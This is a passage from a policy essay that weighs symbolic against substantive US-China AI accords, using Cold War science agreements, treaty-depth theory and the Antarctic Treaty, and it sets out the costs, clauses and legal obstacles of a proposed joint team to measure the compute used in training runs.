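| An unwelcome obligation | A government accepts a specific duty that some powerful part of it would rather not keep | The stations passed again, because the Soviet military opposed them |
| Survival of a crisis | The work continues, as well as the text | Most of the 1972 agreements failed when Washington used them as sanctions |

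On the day of signing, anyone with the text and both states' budgets can check whether the accord includes money, named projects and unwelcome obligations. Access and outputs take a year or two to appear. Nobody can see whether the accord survives a crisis until one comes, but it helps to ask beforehand who could stop the work and how easily.

No single score captures how useful these accords were. The magnetohydrodynamic generator was a named project with a large budget, but its most expensive American part ended up in storage. The earthquake work cost far less and gave both countries data for years. An accord can also produce good science without being good evidence of a rival's intentions, because a hostile state may be happy to exchange earthquake records.

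Objections to an accord are evidence of its substance only when they concern a particular duty. The Soviet generals had specific objections to American instruments near their test site. The agreement renewed in 2024 did not require anyone to start a project, so American lawmakers' attacks on the renewal don't show that it had substance.

### Why states keep easy promises

A government proves little when it defends a modest accord by pointing out that both sides have always kept it, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars who had found that states usually obey international agreements even when nobody punishes violations. These scholars attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and concluded that governments should deal with them through consultation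 and technical help.

Downs and his co-authors accept that states generally comply with their agreements, but think this is because governments choose which ones to sign. They compare treaties to school concerts. A school board member finds that orchestras in her district make as few mistakes as those in a neighbouring one, although her district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

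They call the missing measure "depth", meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their model shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each is tempted to cheat by keeping its tariff high. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Under their assumptions, the threat of going back to high tariffs for two periods can protect a cut of 5%, but even the threat of going back permanently can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

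Several well-known agreements are shallow by this measure. The treaty from the second round of US–Soviet strategic arms talks allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50–70%, roughly what both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

Downs and his co-authors measure an agreement's depth against a guess about what would have happened without it, and they admit that the guess is crude. They also concede that some arms treaties signed around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. They suspect that these cuts reflect a collapsing political system, which is plausible but hard to test. Their theory also concerns agreements in which states promise to reduce something harmful, such as tariffs or pollution. A joint research accord limits nothing, so it is shallow by design, and a perfect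 record of compliance with one is no reason to expect that the same governments would obey a limit on AI.

The history of oil tanker rules suggests how research could help with a deeper agreement. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged 3 to 30 times the limit. Governments then began to require separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. Compliance became almost perfect, partly because a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The old rule failed largely because violations were hard to catch, and the new one worked because compliance was easy to check. Researchers working on AI verification would be looking for something similarly easy to check.

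### What a symbolic accord is good for

Supporters of symbolic accords say that these agreements give scientists permission to talk to each other. A government scientist who wants to call a colleague in a rival country has to justify the call to security officers, which is easier if the two presidents have signed something that encourages such contact. Soviet ocean scientists benefited from this in the 1970s. Permission helps less when there is no money to act on it or when reviewers are hostile, as the 2024 science agreement has shown so far.

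An accord can also keep a channel open. After the Geneva talks lapsed, different officials had to start again 28 months later. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials think such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington would benefit from that insight even if the talks never led to an agreement, but Chinese officials also know the talks provide it and may say less as a result.

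The new US-China incident channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, Bessent said, according to Sputnik. But the September announcement gave no starting date, and the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it left open which incidents would count and what information the governments would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel. Until the governments take those steps, the channel is only a promise to talk. A working channel would have more substance than many research agreements, because it would require companies to report incidents that some of them would rather not disclose.

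### The worry about substitution

Critics fear that easy accords take the place of harder ones. Leaders get credit for a signing ceremony, and the few officials who understand the subject spend their time preparing for meetings. When someone asks what the government is doing about the danger, it can point to the accord.

Downs and his co-authors cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to clean up the sea. Governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and pollution kept increasing. The case fits the worry that an easy accord can take the place of a stricter one, but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows whether the same governments would have signed a stricter plan. Most observers think a treaty limiting what the two countries may build in AI is out of reach for now, so a joint research accord has little to displace. The risk of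 displacing a stricter treaty would grow after a serious accident, when the public might demand real limits and the governments might offer another round of talks instead.

Defenders of easy accords reply that such accords help states reach harder ones later. Downs and his co-authors accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they doubt it will deepen without more enforcement.

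#### From the Geophysical Year to the Antarctic Treaty

Antarctica is the best-known example of joint research between rivals that was followed by a useful accord. During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from 67 countries studied the Earth and its atmosphere. Twelve of those countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked in Antarctica. In December 1959 the same twelve signed a treaty that reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and put territorial claims on hold. Article VII lets each country send observers with "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica".

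According to this account, joint science led within two years to foreign inspectors with a right to go anywhere, which the Soviet Union had resisted elsewhere. American documents from the time show that growing trust played a small part in this.

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. In 1948 the United States proposed running the continent jointly with them, and they refused. According to Dobransky's *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* (2014), most of Eisenhower's planners in 1954 wanted the United States to announce a claim of its own, but Eisenhower thought this premature. His advisers agreed that the Soviet Union should be excluded from any negotiation.

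In May 1957, American planners still aimed to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica. A draft policy that Boggs (1957) circulated to them that month, in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, sought control by friendly powers that would "exclude our most probable enemies". The planners proposed to announce an American claim on 1 January 1959, the day after the International Geophysical Year ended, because scientists and intelligence officials thought an earlier claim might endanger the "highly satisfactory cooperation" with other countries, including the Soviet Union. Although it was only a draft, it is good evidence that joint science delayed a move that would have made a treaty harder.

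The same draft also described a second effect, which was that Soviet expeditions had arrived for the IGY, built stations in the area Australia claimed, and looked likely to stay. A secret cable of February 1957, held by the National Archives of Australia, shows that the Australian government opposed extending the IGY because it wanted to prevent an indefinite Soviet presence. Once the stations existed, no Western government had a practical way to remove them.

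In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. Eisenhower said the purpose was to continue the cooperation of the IGY after it ended. By October 1959 the U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* listed the Soviet Union as an essential party, without which the United States should not sign. In about two and a half years, American policy had gone from excluding Moscow to requiring its signature, because the IGY had established the Soviets in Antarctica and they could not be ignored.

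The Antarctic Treaty also had causes that predate the International Geophysical Year (IGY). Diplomats had been discussing a settlement since the late 1940s, and according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists and politicians fall into step*, scientists used those discussions to win support for their research, so diplomacy also helped the science. In June 1950 Moscow demanded a part in any settlement, in a note reprinted as *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950*. *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty* (2009) calls the idea that the IGY produced the treaty a "creation myth" that mixes an important truth with a good deal of misinformation and undervalues the non-scientists who had argued for international control since 1910.

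The superpowers also gave up little. American planners believed Antarctica had little or no economic value at the time. Neither superpower recognised anyone's territorial claims, and Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that the two agreed thoroughly at the conference. Even so, the preparatory talks lasted from May 1958 to October 1959, according to *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59* (Beck, 1985). The clause freezing territorial claims caused serious difficulty early in 1959, when it appeared acceptable to every country except the Soviet Union, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations*.

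Accepting inspectors in Antarctica did not make the Soviet Union more willing to accept them at home. Five months after the Antarctic Treaty took effect, the Soviet government withdrew its offer to let inspectors check suspicious tremors on its own territory.

The case therefore supports a narrow version of the reply, that joint science can prepare the way for a harder agreement on the same subject if the stakes are low and the science changes the practical situation. It offers much less support for an accord that consists only of meetings. The International Geophysical Year had stations, expeditions, a fixed end date and Soviet scientists living on land that an American ally claimed, so it would have passed most of the six tests.

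### Two drafts of an AI accord

The two governments could sign an agreement close to the annual exchange of views they have already announced. Or they could set up a joint team to work on a problem such as measuring how much computing power a training run used. Comparing the clauses shows which commitments are substantive.

| Clause | Annual exchange of views | Joint verification team |
|---|---|---|
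| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI | To build, test and publish a meter for training runs |
| People | About ten officials from each side, chosen each year | Ten researchers from each side, named for the whole term, with one leader each |
| Money | Each side pays its own travel | Each government pays half of a fixed budget |
| Place | The two capitals in turn | One laboratory in each country, with staff from both in each |
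| Materials | Published guidelines | Openly released models and older chips, and nothing from inside a company |
| Security review | Each side clears its own statements | Both governments approve a list of topics, people and equipment before work starts, and anything new needs a fresh review |
| Results | A joint statement, if the two sides can agree on one | Code, data and failed attempts, published every six months |
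| Hardest duty | To turn up | To let the team publish a result on an approved topic even if it embarrasses the government |
| Ending | When one side stops coming | After three years, unless both governments renew it |

#### What each would cost

The exchange would cost each government well under $500,000 a year, mostly for the time of officials preparing for it.

The joint team would cost far more, though still a modest amount, at roughly $10.4 million a year or $31 million over three years. This assumes 20 researchers at $300,000 each a year with overheads ($6 million), 128 chips rented all year at $3 an hour each ($3.4 million), and perhaps $1 million a year for travel, translation and security staff. The American half, $5.2 million a year, would be about a third of the annual budget of the main federal agency for testing AI, so the agency could not absorb it without new money.

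A cluster of 128 chips would be plenty for the experiments. Continuing to train an open model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of text would take about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations (6 × parameters × tokens). If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would finish in under three hours, so the team could run hundreds of trials a year. But a meter that works on 128 chips might fail on a cluster of 100,000, where more machines break down and more of the time is spent moving data. The team could not test the meter at that scale within this budget.

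The political risk would be higher too. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, The Straits Times reported. A member of Congress who voted soon afterwards to fund a laboratory shared with Chinese researchers would have to defend that vote.

#### How they do on the tests

The exchange has no dedicated money or named projects, and its only joint output is a statement. Officials get access to each other but not to any laboratories. Neither side has to do anything unwelcome, unless the governments add a duty such as answering written questions about past accidents. The exchange is easy to cancel in a crisis and fairly easy to resume, though the years after Geneva show that neither government may try. Its value therefore depends on the benefits a symbolic accord can offer, which are permission to cooperate and an open channel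 between the governments.

The joint team meets the test for funding, provided both governments set aside money, and the test for named projects. Its output would also pass, because a similar meter published by a university would not have been through two years of attempts by Chinese and American specialists to fool it. The team only partly meets the test for access, because the researchers would know each other's colleagues and equipment well but would see no commercial data centre.

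The accord does less well at imposing an unwelcome obligation. A government might dislike a published finding that its preferred method doesn't work, but accepting one is a small sacrifice. Beijing or Washington could also join to learn how a meter works before trying to defeat one. The accord would be nearly as shallow as the exchange, in the sense Downs and his co-authors intended, since neither government would have to change how it builds AI.

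The governments could deepen the accord by adding a clause that lets the team test the finished meter in a working data centre on each government's territory in the third year. That would be a real concession, closer to the inspectors' rights in Antarctica. It would also raise the risks of sabotage and of exposing secrets, which the rest of the draft keeps low, and companies would fight it. A sensible compromise would be to leave the clause out at first and require both governments to decide on it at renewal.

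It is hard to predict whether an accord will last. A three-year term lets each government leave quietly, but it also means the work ends unless the governments renew it. An accord signed in early 2027 would expire in early 2030, a year after Trump leaves office, so a different president would decide whether to renew it. Publishing every six months preserves the work the team has already done.

### Legal obstacles to the joint team

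American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese visitor, the law generally treats that as an export to China. Published information and basic research meant for publication are largely exempt, so the draft's promise to publish everything has a legal purpose as well as a scientific one. The exemption doesn't cover equipment. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 also restricts remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese member of the team might therefore need a licence to log in to the American members' computers from Beijing, which is another reason to use older chips.

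The choice of partner also matters, because the US government has put several Chinese AI companies and research institutes on its Entity List, and American organisations need a licence to send them controlled items. China's Data Security Law could delay results leaving the country, so the security review would have to settle in advance what may cross the border.

Funding rules would exclude some of the obvious American sponsors. The spending clause that stops NASA from working with China also covers the White House's science office. When that office hosted Chinese officials in 2011, the GAO found that it had broken the law, while the Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The agency that tests AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which the clause doesn't cover, but Congress could add the department. The agency could start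 a joint project with money it already has, but the project would then compete with its ordinary work, as the projects of 1972 did.

Signing would also be awkward, because the trade negotiators who lead the dialogue don't employ anyone who could do the research. American officials say the narrowed 2024 science agreement excludes AI, so the team would need a separate agreement. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng could announce it. The State Department and China's science ministry, which have handled science agreements before, could sign it after the usual interagency review. The Commerce Department is the natural place for the American half of the team, since it also issues export licences. China would have to name one institute with the authority to make commitments.

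All of this needs Trump's support, and VOA reported that he does not want to share the American lead in AI with China. The experts it interviewed did not expect the dialogue to cover technological cooperation. An open meter would give away very little of that lead, but someone would have to persuade him of that.

A foundation and two universities could try the same project without public money, as the NRDC did in Kazakhstan. They would avoid the funding rules but not the export controls, and the Chinese researchers would still need official approval. Governments would also find it easier to reject the meter's readings if they had not helped build it.
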